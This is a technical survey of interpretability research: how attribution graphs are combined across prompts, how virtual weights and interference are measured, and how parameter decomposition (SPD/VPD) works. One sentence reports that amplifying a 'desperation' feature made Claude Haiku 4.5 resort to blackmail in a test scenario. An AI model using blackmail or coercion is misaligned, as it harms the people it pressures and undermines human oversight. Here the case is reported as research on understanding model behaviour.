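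They compared this algorithm with a greedy search that adds the most helpful feature at each step. On nine real datasets with 8 to 20 features, their algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy search in 211. Greedy search can fail badly when features matter only in combination, because none of them looks helpful on its own. They built artificial examples where the greedy search nearly always failed.

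On the real data, however, the greedy search always came within 0.018 of the best set and finished in a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes to find sets of five features on the datasets described in detail. The new algorithm's formal guarantee was also weak in these tests, because *ε* was set to 0.35 and even an empty explanation can't have an error above 0.5. The evidence that the algorithm performs well therefore comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

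These results, like the earlier one, don't carry over to circuits. The assumption of independent features is also a poor fit for text, where each word depends heavily on its neighbours.

### Which features count as the same

Every attribution graph of a model draws on the same transcoder, so feature number 5,000 is the same feature on every prompt. Matching the graphs is still not simple, because different features can have the same effect. For example, no feature that promotes "during" was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word.

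To see what this does to pooling, suppose there are four such features. Each is active on three of the twelve prompts, and whenever it is active it raises the score of "during" by 1. These are some ways to combine the twelve graphs:

- If we average each feature's effect, every one of the four gets 0.25 and may fall below the cut-off.
- If we keep the features that appear in at least half of the graphs, we lose all four, and with them a step that happens on every prompt.
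- If we keep every feature that appears anywhere, the combined graph shows four features apparently working together, although they never do.
- If we group the four features first, the group has an effect of 1 on all twelve prompts.

Grouping works best here, but it needs a criterion that doesn't depend on the desired result, because a researcher with enough freedom to group features could make almost any step look universal.

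Graphs also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, took the graph for a single prompt, pruned it with several different settings and calculated for each edge

*s*(*e*) = share of the pruned graphs that contain edge *e*.

Edges that remain under every pruning setting are "core", other edges that remain under at least half are "contingent", and the rest are "noise". In one analysis with three settings, only 2.5% of the edges were core and 73% were noise. With nine settings that varied more, the average Jaccard index between two versions of the same graph was 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B. Pruning therefore probably also causes some of the disagreement between graphs for different prompts.

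If each setting is stricter than the last, the core is just the strictest version of the graph, and the comparison adds nothing. Parekh avoided this by making some settings strict about nodes and lenient about edges, and others the reverse. Replacing the core nodes' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer shifted the output towards that answer 57% as much as replacing the activations of all the nodes in the combined graphs. Replacing those of random nodes shifted it 20% as much.

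This consensus is over settings for one prompt, but researchers could report disagreement between prompts in the same way. Calling that disagreement "noise" would be misleading, though. An edge that appears on only 10% of prompts might be an accident of pruning, or it might be essential to how the model handles a small family of prompts.

### Grouping features by what they do

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) presents a five-step automatic method for grouping and describing the parts of many attribution graphs. The paper traces individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but the method would also work with transcoder features.

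1. **Trace.** They make a graph for every prompt in a dataset, keeping neurons whose contribution is at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's top five next tokens.

2. **Profile.** For each prompt, every neuron gets two lists of numbers, which together form its attribution profile. The input list estimates how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The output list estimates how much the neuron contributed to each of the top candidate answers. Each entry is a value multiplied by a gradient. For neuron *m* and candidate answer *j*, for example, the output entry is *m* × (∂ score of *j* / ∂*m*).

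3. **Compare.** On each prompt where two neurons both appear, the method computes the cosine similarity *a* of their input lists and *b* of their output lists, and replaces negative values with zero. It combines the two with the harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is high only if both are high. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the model towards different answers therefore get a low score. The final similarity of the two neurons is the average over all prompts where both appear, or zero if there are none.

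4. **Cluster.** The method treats these similarities as the strengths of links in a network and divides the network where the links are weak, a technique called spectral clustering. The resulting groups are the supernodes. A researcher chooses how many there should be.

5. **Describe.** One language model proposes descriptions of the inputs that activate a supernode and the outputs it promotes. Another model has to predict the supernode's profile from a description alone. The score of the description is the correlation between the predicted profile and the real one, and the method keeps the description with the highest score.

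ADAG was tested on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". Earlier manual studies had shown that models answer this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For eight supernodes that people had already put together, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for an expert's. For outputs, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's scored 0.65. The automatic scores use the best of 20 attempts for each supernode.

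They then ran the whole method on the dataset, with the number of supernodes set to 64. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they set a supernode labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero, the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Setting a supernode for capital cities to zero made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as if it had stopped after the first step. Most of the other supernodes had little effect individually.

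These results support the two-step mechanism, and no person had to choose the groups. But Arora and colleagues report the complete interventions for only three prompts. For the rest of the dataset, the supernodes summarise which neurons behave alike, and nobody has shown that each supernode plays its described role on every prompt.

The supernodes also don't have sharp boundaries. The 64 supernodes scored 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group. Standard clustering methods scored 0.02 or below and often put neurons with opposite effects in the same group, which ADAG almost never did.

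ADAG only partly solves the problem of the "during" features. Two features that never appear on the same prompt get a similarity of zero, even if their functions are alike. They may still end up in the same supernode if both resemble a third feature that appears with each of them. Averaging also loses the number of prompts on which two neurons appear together, so a pair that matched on a single prompt gets the same score as a pair that matched equally well on fifty.

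Arora and colleagues have also used the method to find groups of neurons that affect whether a model gives harmful medical advice.

### Labelling features with test prompts

Probe prompting, the method mentioned earlier for grouping features without human experts, relies on extra prompts. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, start from the attribution graph for one prompt in Gemma 2 2B. A language model then writes four or five related prompts with different content, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". They record where each feature is most active in each prompt, and fixed rules assign it one of four roles:

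- It detects a particular word if its peak is on the same content word, such as "Texas", in at least 80% of the prompts.
- It represents a broader concept if it peaks on several related content words.
- It represents a relationship, such as one place containing another, if its activity is spread over the prompt.
- It is a "say X" feature if it is in a later layer and peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" near the word X.

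Features with the same role and name become a supernode.

The extra prompts can correct mistakes that come from reading a single graph. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature was most active on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. On the other prompts it also peaked on "the" and "as". In each case "capital" came next, so the rules labelled the feature "say capital".

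Graphs that share few features can also be matched by the names and roles of their supernodes. The "Texas" supernode in one graph has the same role as the "Minnesota" supernode in another, because both represent the state that links a city to the state's capital. Birardi and Paulo tested this by suppressing the supernodes for one state and amplifying those for another. If the labels are right, the model should name the other state's capital.

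It did so for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Changing an equal number of random features in the same layers worked for 0.7% of pairs, and changing the features with the most influence in the graph, whatever their label, worked for 4.2%. For swaps from 49 other states to Texas, where a comparison with human-made supernodes was possible, the automatic supernodes succeeded 40 times and the human-made ones 38 times.

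The 72.8% success rate is a best case because, for each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes, searched over strengths, and counted the swap as a success if any version worked. The comparison with random and high-influence features is still fair because those features got a similar search. But someone who had to choose a combination and strength in advance would succeed less often.

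The method also did worse on some other topics. It redirected 77.8% of swaps between fictional characters and their authors, 41.7% between products and company founders, and 18.9% between paintings and painters' first names. All of these tests use templated two-step factual questions, so it is unclear how well the method works on anything else.

The swaps show that the supernodes carry information the model uses to choose its answer, but they don't show how the model gets from one supernode to the next. The supernodes are a causally tested summary, and Birardi and Paulo do not claim to have identified the full mechanism. The method also leaves out features that don't fit its rules or that behave inconsistently across the test prompts. In the Dallas graph, it grouped 458 of 1,182 features. A version made by a person had only 21 features but accounted for less of the influence on the output,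 with a replacement score of 0.30 compared with 0.53 for the method's version.

### Pattern counts and error classifiers

Matching is unnecessary if the combined result ignores what the features represent. Network motif analysis, which biologists developed to study networks such as those that regulate genes, counts small patterns of connections. It then compares the counts with those in randomly rewired networks, where every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges. One common pattern is the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. Lindsey and colleagues found this loop in their graph for the Dallas question, where "Dallas" promotes "Austin" both directly and through "Texas".

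Researchers can average motif counts over graphs from any number of prompts or tasks, but the averages reveal little about the model. Three nodes can be connected in 13 ways, and only 4 are possible in an attribution graph because its edges all run forwards. The other 9 are absent because of how the graph is built. The counts also depend on the transcoder, since a cross-layer transcoder collapses some chains of features into a single step. And a feedforward loop in a graph about capitals looks the same as one in a graph about addition, so motif counts summarise the wiring but lose everything that would identify a mechanism.

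Error classifiers also reduce each graph to a list of numbers, but use it to make predictions. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems in written steps. They replaced the model's MLP layers with transcoders so that they could make an attribution graph for each step. From each graph they calculated measures such as the number of active features, their average and maximum activation, how influential they were and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measures whether the step was wrong.

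The table shows how often the classifier rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The tasks are Boolean logic, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

| Method | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on Boolean logic | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Classifier trained on arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
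| Classifier trained on GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Classifier trained on all three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods missed. But a classifier trained on one task was much less accurate on the others, and in two cases it did worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks mostly fixed this, so one classifier can learn several patterns of error, though it doesn't seem to find a pattern common to errors in general.

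Even on its own task, the classifier would have to flag about 80% of the correct steps in GSM8K to catch 95% of the wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues also consider the method too resource-intensive for routine use and intend it as a research tool.

The shape of the graph mattered least. On arithmetic, removing the measures of how the features were connected lowered the classifier's score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the measures of how active and influential the features were lowered it to 88.3%. The classifier can predict that a step is wrong, but it can't explain the mistake because its inputs don't include what any feature represents.

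To find the cause of an error, Zhao and colleagues had to go back to a single graph. In one problem, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After correctly adding 5 and 9, it multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, partly because a feature in a late layer was unusually active. The researchers found that this feature was associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model did the steps in the right order and got the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough. These interventions show that the classifier can help researchers find the cause of a mistake, but they explain only two mistakes and don't show how many others have the same causes.

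## Weights between features that hold for every input

An edge in an attribution graph combines a virtual weight, which is the same on every prompt, with activations and attention patterns that vary between prompts. Researchers can also study the virtual weights without any prompts. These weights are an exact link between the explanation of one example and a description meant for every input.

### The fixed part of an edge

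Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed how to separate the two parts. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it is active. Suppose an earlier feature *s* has activation *a* and decoder vector *d*, and a later feature *t* has encoder vector *e*. Then *s* adds *a* × *d* to the residual stream, and *t* reads the stream by taking its dot product with *e*. The contribution of *s* to the input of *t* is therefore

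*a* × (*d* · *e*).

The virtual weight from feature *s* to feature *t* is *V*(*s*→*t*) = *d* · *e*, where *d* is the decoder vector of *s* and *e* is the encoder vector of *t*. If *d* = (2, 1) and *e* = (1, −0.5), the weight is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If *s* has an activation of 2 on one prompt and 4 on another, its contributions to *t* are 3 and 6, but the weight is 1.5 on both. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so Ameisen and colleagues add up its decoder vectors for all the layers between *s* and *t* before taking the dot product.

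This covers only features at the same token position. Anything that moves between positions has to go through attention. Each attention head has a fixed table of weights that transforms whatever it moves, so there is also a fixed connection *V*ₕ(*s*→*t*) through each head *h*. But the head multiplies it by *p*ₕ, the amount of attention that one position pays to the other on this prompt. If we leave out routes through several heads in a row, an edge in the graph is

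*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a* × *V*(*s*→*t*) + *a* × Σₕ *p*ₕ × *V*ₕ(*s*→*t*),

where the first term is zero if the two features are at different positions. Someone who knows all the weights needs only the activations and attention patterns to work out the edges for a new prompt.

The separation works only because the transcoder replaces the nonlinear MLP layer, so virtual weights describe the transcoder's version of the computation. If a transcoder approximates the model badly, its virtual weights will still be the same for every input, but they will describe the model incorrectly on all of them.

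Dunefsky and colleagues use surnames to illustrate why fixed weights are useful. If patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, we still don't know whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do. The virtual weights into the later feature at least show every earlier feature that could activate it. We can do the same for tokens by taking the dot product of each token's embedding (its starting vector) with the feature's encoder vector. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds mainly to Polish surnames.

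Dunefsky and colleagues chose features at random and tried to work out what each one responded to without reading any text that activated it. They could use activations on particular prompts, but the text was hidden and they could identify tokens only by position. In one case, the important inputs came from features whose weights linked them to semicolons, opening brackets, surnames, and years such as 1973. They guessed that the feature they were studying fires on semicolons in academic citations, and its top-activating examples confirmed this. They used the weights to interpret each input feature, but needed activations on particular prompts to find which inputs mattered.

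*Circuit Insights* (2025) describes WeightLens, an automatic method that relies more heavily on weights. It treats a connection as meaningful only if it is far larger than the others, then checks that the relevant token activates the feature in every context. Features that depend on context fail this check, so the weights alone are not enough to describe them.

### Connections that the model never uses

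Many virtual weights are useless because features have to share the residual stream. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) demonstrates this with a small network that has to copy 100 features through a layer with only 20 dimensions. Ideally, each feature would connect to its own copy with a weight of 1, and the other 9,900 weights would be zero. The table of these weights would have rank 100, but anything that passes through 20 dimensions has a rank of at most 20. Some of the 9,900 weights therefore have to be nonzero, even though they don't help with the task.

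Some weights between features are useful, and others are interference. When Olah and colleagues trained a network twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size. Discarding the small weights would therefore have removed some useful ones and kept some interference.

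Real models seem to have the same problem. In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature connected it to features with no clear relation to games. They then checked all the connections of 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest 0.0001% of positive weights, a substantial share joined features that were never active together. A positive weight has no effect on the output at a token where its source is inactive or its target stays inactive. They call this evidence suggestive, because some of these connections might matter on rare text outside the sample.

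### Correcting for interference

The usual correction is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues define two versions. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is the average contribution of *s* to *t*, with contexts where *t* is inactive counted as zero:

ERA(*s*→*t*) = E[*a*ₛ × 1(*a*ₜ > 0)] × *V*(*s*→*t*).

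Here *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ are the two activations, 1(*a*ₜ > 0) is 1 if *t* is active and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over a dataset. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so the target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to contexts where *t* is strongly active:

TWERA(*s*→*t*) = (E[*a*ₜ × *a*ₛ] / E[*a*ₜ]) × *V*(*s*→*t*).

Suppose that *s* has a weight of 5 to feature *t* and a weight of only 0.5 to feature *u*, and that the dataset has four contexts:

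| Context | Activation of *s* | Activation of *t* | Activation of *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Features *s* and *t* are never active together, so both corrected values for the large weight are zero. For the small weight,

ERA(*s*→*u*) = (2 + 4)/4 × 0.5 = 0.75, and

TWERA(*s*→*u*) = (2 × 1 + 4 × 3)/(1 + 3) × 0.5 = 1.75.

The two measures also differ for rare features. Adding 96 contexts in which none of these features is active would reduce ERA to 0.03 but leave TWERA at 1.75.

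When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of the top connections made sense. Connections to another "say a game name" feature and to a feature for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated ones dropped out.

However, TWERA does more than remove interference. A weight of only 0.1 has a TWERA of 2 if *s* has an average activation of 20 when *t* fires, which would rank it above the connection from *s* to *u* in the example. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections with extremely small virtual weights and high TWERA values. Ranking by TWERA depends heavily on which features tend to occur together, and two features can occur together without either affecting the other much.

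Inhibition causes the opposite problem. If the weight from *s* to *t* in the table were −5, the activations would be what we'd expect if *s* were switching *t* off, but the corrected value would still be zero. Both measures give the same value for a connection that always prevents a feature from firing as for one that does nothing. They also leave out everything that travels through attention.

Even when the correction works, ranking connections by ERA or TWERA produces a distributional claim, because both are averages over a dataset, whereas a virtual weight is the same on every input. A connection that never matters on the 150 million tokens might matter on a prompt designed to exploit it. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. They think researchers can probably ignore interference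 weights when studying whether a model is aligned, but are not fully convinced.

They also compared four low-compute ways of finding the useful weights in a toy model: the size of the weight, two measures similar to ERA and TWERA, and how often the connection has any effect. They checked these against the actual effect of removing each weight. All four did much better when scored by how much of the network's performance the selected weights accounted for than by how many of the useful weights were found, so many of the useful weights they missed were presumably not very important.

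### Addition over 10,000 sums

Another way to reduce interference is to study only features that are active on a narrow set of inputs. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the virtual weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. There were 2,931 such features in the 18-layer model, which gets 98.6% of the sums right. They found similar but more precise features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gets every sum right.

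Comparing the grids that show when each feature is active made sense of most of the connections. Features for a particular number feed lookup features, which feed sum features, which promote the answer. The graph for 36+59 had suggested this sequence for one pair of digits. The virtual weights show that lookups for other pairs, such as 7 and 8, feed the same kind of "ends in 5" feature. They also show that some lookups promote possible answers without going through a sum feature. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

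This partly answers the objection that a graph for one sum gives no information about other sums. It shows that the connections for other digits exist and have the same form, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses each of them. The restriction to addition doesn't remove all interference, because two features could each be active on 10 sums without ever being active on the same one. The virtual weights also leave out the step in which attention moves information about the two numbers to the "=" sign.

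*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a rival account, based on a helix of numbers, of the same 10,000 sums in three other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the residual stream for a number *n* is approximately a fixed matrix times nine quantities: *n* itself, and the sine and cosine of 2π*n*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each *T* works like a clock face with *T* hours. On the 10-hour clock, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, or 5 o'clock. Adding angles therefore gives the last digit of 6 + 9 without a separate lookup for each pair.

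To test whether the model uses this structure, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the first number changed, then replaced that number's activations with ones calculated from the formula for the original number. If the formula captures what the model uses, the score for the original answer should rise. It rose by up to 7.21 on average over 100 pairs of prompts, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real activations for the original number. A general-purpose summary of the activations, also with nine components, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting the formula, the result had no causal effect, so the formula can't fit arbitrary data.

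They describe the rest of the computation in GPT-J as follows:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the representations of both numbers to the last token.
2. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 combine them into a representation of the sum.
3. Later MLP layers turn this representation into the answer.

These results are good evidence that the helix matters for addition, but the tests used only prompts that the model got right, so they don't explain the 19.5% of sums that GPT-J got wrong. On three other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the formula did worse than the general-purpose summary, which suggests that the models represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

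Some of Anthropic's researchers have since conceded part of the argument. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues write that the lookup account is accurate in some sense but "misses key structure in the model, and is highly inefficient". They instead replace each MLP layer with a set of linear transformations, only a few of which are active at a time. A single transformation can act on many numbers in the same way, so the replacement doesn't need a separate feature for each pair of digits. In the 18-layer model, it matched the original layer's response to small changes in input more closely than a transcoder did. Interference was still a problem, and the pairs of features that interacted most strongly through a given transformation were hard to interpret.

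Choosing different features would give different virtual weights for the same model, so a weight can be the same on every input without being part of the best description.

### Every weight in a one-layer model

ERA and TWERA only estimate which connections matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026) measures this more directly in a model small enough to study weight by weight. The model has 2.9 million parameters, one layer, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It was trained on English text and code, and a transcoder with 4,096 features was then trained to imitate its MLP layer. The model has no normalisation, so the virtual weights are exact products of its weight matrices and those of the transcoder.

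The researchers calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They also included the weights that determine where each head attends, which ERA and TWERA ignore. These came to about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The original model has far fewer because all these connections share a residual stream of only 256 numbers. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded version reproduces the original model's outputs exactly.

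They gave each weight two scores:

- **Effectiveness** is an estimate of how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse.
- **Helpfulness** is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove the weight. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so a negative score means that the model does better without the weight.

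For a weight *w* that leads directly to an output token, the effectiveness is

½ × *w*² × E[*s*² × *p*(1 − *p*)],

where *s* is the activation of the source and *p* is the probability of the output token. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes a large weight ineffective if its target is never plausible. Take *s* = 1. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0008, while a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.32. The second weight is half as large but 400 times as effective.

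This explains why the large weight from "IN" to "utions" matters so little. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model has to predict a final "E". The weight pushes it towards "utions" instead, but other parts of the model override this push. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". It is also harmful, because any probability that "utions" gains after "IN" lowers the probability of the right answer. Sorting by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

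In other cases the largest weights are the useful ones. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text lead to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters. Sorting by effectiveness doesn't remove all the harmful weights. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, sorting moved some irrelevant Arabic-script tokens down the list but left harmful weights among the helpful ones.

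A feature that fires on line breaks in computer code shows why inhibition matters. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but these are roughly constant once inputs through attention are included. The direct weight from the line-break token is small. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens make the feature selective. Attention provides a similar signal for line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights cancel it for the other whitespace. TWERA could easily miss these weights because they work by keeping the feature off. The effectiveness score includes them because it compares the feature's activation with and without each weight.

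In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful. In each group of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective made almost no difference.

The researchers then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The loss started at 3.38 and rose by about 0.01 with 70% of the weights removed and by about 0.07 with 85% removed. A rise of 0.07 means the probability of the correct token falls by about 7% on a typical prediction. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more.

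Most virtual weights are therefore unnecessary, but 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the model. Removing 99% of the virtual weights left roughly as many as the original model has parameters, but made the model perform much worse.

A better measure of effectiveness would probably make little difference, because so many of the weights are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. But an estimated 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. Even 2.43% is about 8 million weights. These estimates also add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, and removing many together may have a different effect.

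### How far this reaches in larger models

In large models, virtual weights have so far been most useful for studying a few chosen features. Ameisen and colleagues report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the inputs to features for "harmful requests" included features for many specific kinds of harm. A graph of one refusal would show only the kinds present in the refused prompt.

These weights can also help to predict what a feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features that are active when a model answers "What is the color of grass?". Both respond to text about green and promote green-related words, but inhibiting the first changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second does nothing. The later features they connect to, ranked by TWERA, show this difference. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second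 connects mostly to features for the hexadecimal colour codes used in software. This suggested a new test, asking the model for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the second feature changed that answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

To see whether this works more generally, the researchers collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer when they inhibited it, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would score 0.5 on average. When Claude saw only the texts that activated each feature most, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the output tokens that each feature promotes improved the score slightly, to 0.446. Adding the later features instead improved it to 0.381,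 and using all three gave 0.355.

Anthropic calls this improvement modest, and it is also uncertain because there were only 10 groups. In a separate example, only one of the features related to desperation had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than describing it. It was also the only one that made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers amplified it. In these cases the virtual weights led to predictions about behaviour that the researchers could check, which is better evidence than connections that look sensible.

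Doing this for a whole large model is much harder. The 30 million features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs, and even in the one-layer model, calculating helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much computation. In models with more layers, features can also connect through several attention heads in a row, and the fixed weights along such a route are not much use unless we know what each head attends to and when. The one-layer study shows that interference exists in a trained language model, but its percentages may not hold for larger ones.

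Researchers can train a replacement model to have few connections instead of sorting through many afterwards. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, the researcher jacobcd52 does this by learning which virtual weights to keep while training the features. The method can keep negative weights, through which one feature inhibits another. In a six-layer model with 70 million parameters, many of the remaining connections made sense. But one feature, for capitalised words after "of", still had 169 inputs, most of them separate features for "of" in different contexts. Many other features never activated, and the memory needed grows with the square of the number of features. jacobcd52 doubted that the result was much more informative than the largest virtual weights between ordinary features.

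Those 169 inputs reflect the same problem as the millions of helpful weights in the one-layer model. If there were a single feature for "of", one connection might replace most of them. The researchers who studied the one-layer model also suspect that better units would help more than a better way of filtering weights. For example, thousands of connections between individual tokens might reduce to the rule that word-ending tokens lead to word-beginning tokens. One place to look for such units is the model's own parameters, although the researchers expect interference in the connections between pieces of parameters too.

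## Splitting a model's parameters into shared parts

Parameter decomposition rewrites a model's weights as a sum of simple parts. The parts are the same for every input, but only a few should be needed for any one input. The explanation of a single example is the list of parts needed for that example, and the global explanation is the full set of parts. Explanations of different examples all draw on this set, so in principle nobody has to match them afterwards.

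*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the interpretability company Goodfire, introduced the most developed version of this approach, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The approach can separate a model's mechanisms only if the model doesn't use all of them on every input, which Bushnaq and colleagues assume.

### Subcomponents and causal importance

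VPD splits each weight matrix *W* into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

If the activations entering the matrix are *x*, the first subcomponent outputs *u*₁ × (*v*₁ · *x*). This is *u*₁ scaled by how far *x* points along *v*₁, so the subcomponent has no effect on inputs where *v*₁ · *x* is zero. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't capture. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

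Any selection of subcomponents is itself a set of weights for the original architecture, unlike a selection of transcoder features.

Each subcomponent has a causal importance *g* at each token position, where *g* = 0 means we should be able to remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the model's output, and *g* = 1 means we can't remove any of it. Measuring *g* directly would take too many runs of the model, so a second network learns to predict it from the model's activations. Judging by its dimensions, this network has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under study. Because the lists of important subcomponents come from a large network that nobody has explained, we have to judge them by how well they perform in tests.

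Training includes such a test. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask,

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 always has a mask of 1. With *g* = 0 the mask can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and with *g* = 0.6 it can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Δ always counts as unimportant. Whatever the values of *r*, the masked model should give nearly the same output as the original.

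Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the output when *r* is random | the important subcomponents are enough on average |
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in the output when an optimiser chooses *r* to do as much damage as possible | they are enough even in bad cases |
| Importance minimality | the sum of *g*ᵖ over all subcomponents, where *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training | each input needs few subcomponents |
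| Frequency minimality | subcomponents that are important at many positions | unrelated mechanisms end up in separate subcomponents |
| Delta-L2 | the squared entries of Δ | the subcomponents add up to the original weights |

Both reconstruction losses use the KL divergence, which measures how much the masked model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical.

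The frequency loss discourages a single rank-one matrix from combining two unrelated mechanisms that are rarely active together. Splitting such a matrix in two wouldn't lower the importance loss, since one of the halves would still be important whenever the whole was. It would lower the frequency loss, which grows slightly faster than the frequency itself. A subcomponent that is fully important at *s* positions in a batch adds *s* × log₂(1 + *s*) to this loss, before dividing by the number of positions. One that is fully important at 50 positions adds about 284, while two that are fully important at 25 positions each add about 235 in total.

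### What changed from the 2025 version

An earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), made every part as large as the whole model, which took too much memory. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many parts an input could use. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed both problems with a new method, SPD, which introduced the rank-one subcomponents, the predicted importances and the random masks. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, but the paper did not apply it to a language model.

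VPD adds the adversarial and frequency losses to SPD. SPD used a tiny separate network to predict each subcomponent's importance, based only on how strongly that subcomponent responded to the input. VPD instead uses a single network that takes activations from every layer as input.

The adversarial loss matters because random masks can miss rare combinations that badly distort the output. If one combination in a million does this, random sampling will almost never find it, but an optimiser might. Bushnaq and colleagues found such combinations in decompositions trained without an adversary.

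### Why the test covers every combination

Which parts count as important depends on how we remove the others. Suppose that either A or B alone is enough for the right output, as with the two refusal pathways described earlier. Suppose also that C adds 5 to the score of some answer and D subtracts 5. The table gives the shortest possible list of important parts under each removal rule.

| Ablation rule | Redundant parts A and B | Cancelling parts C and D |
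|---|---|---|
| One at a time: a part is important if removing it alone changes the output | neither | both |
| All at once: removing all unlisted parts together must not change the output | one of the two | neither |
| Any combination: removing any of the unlisted parts, wholly or partly, must not change the output | one of the two | both |

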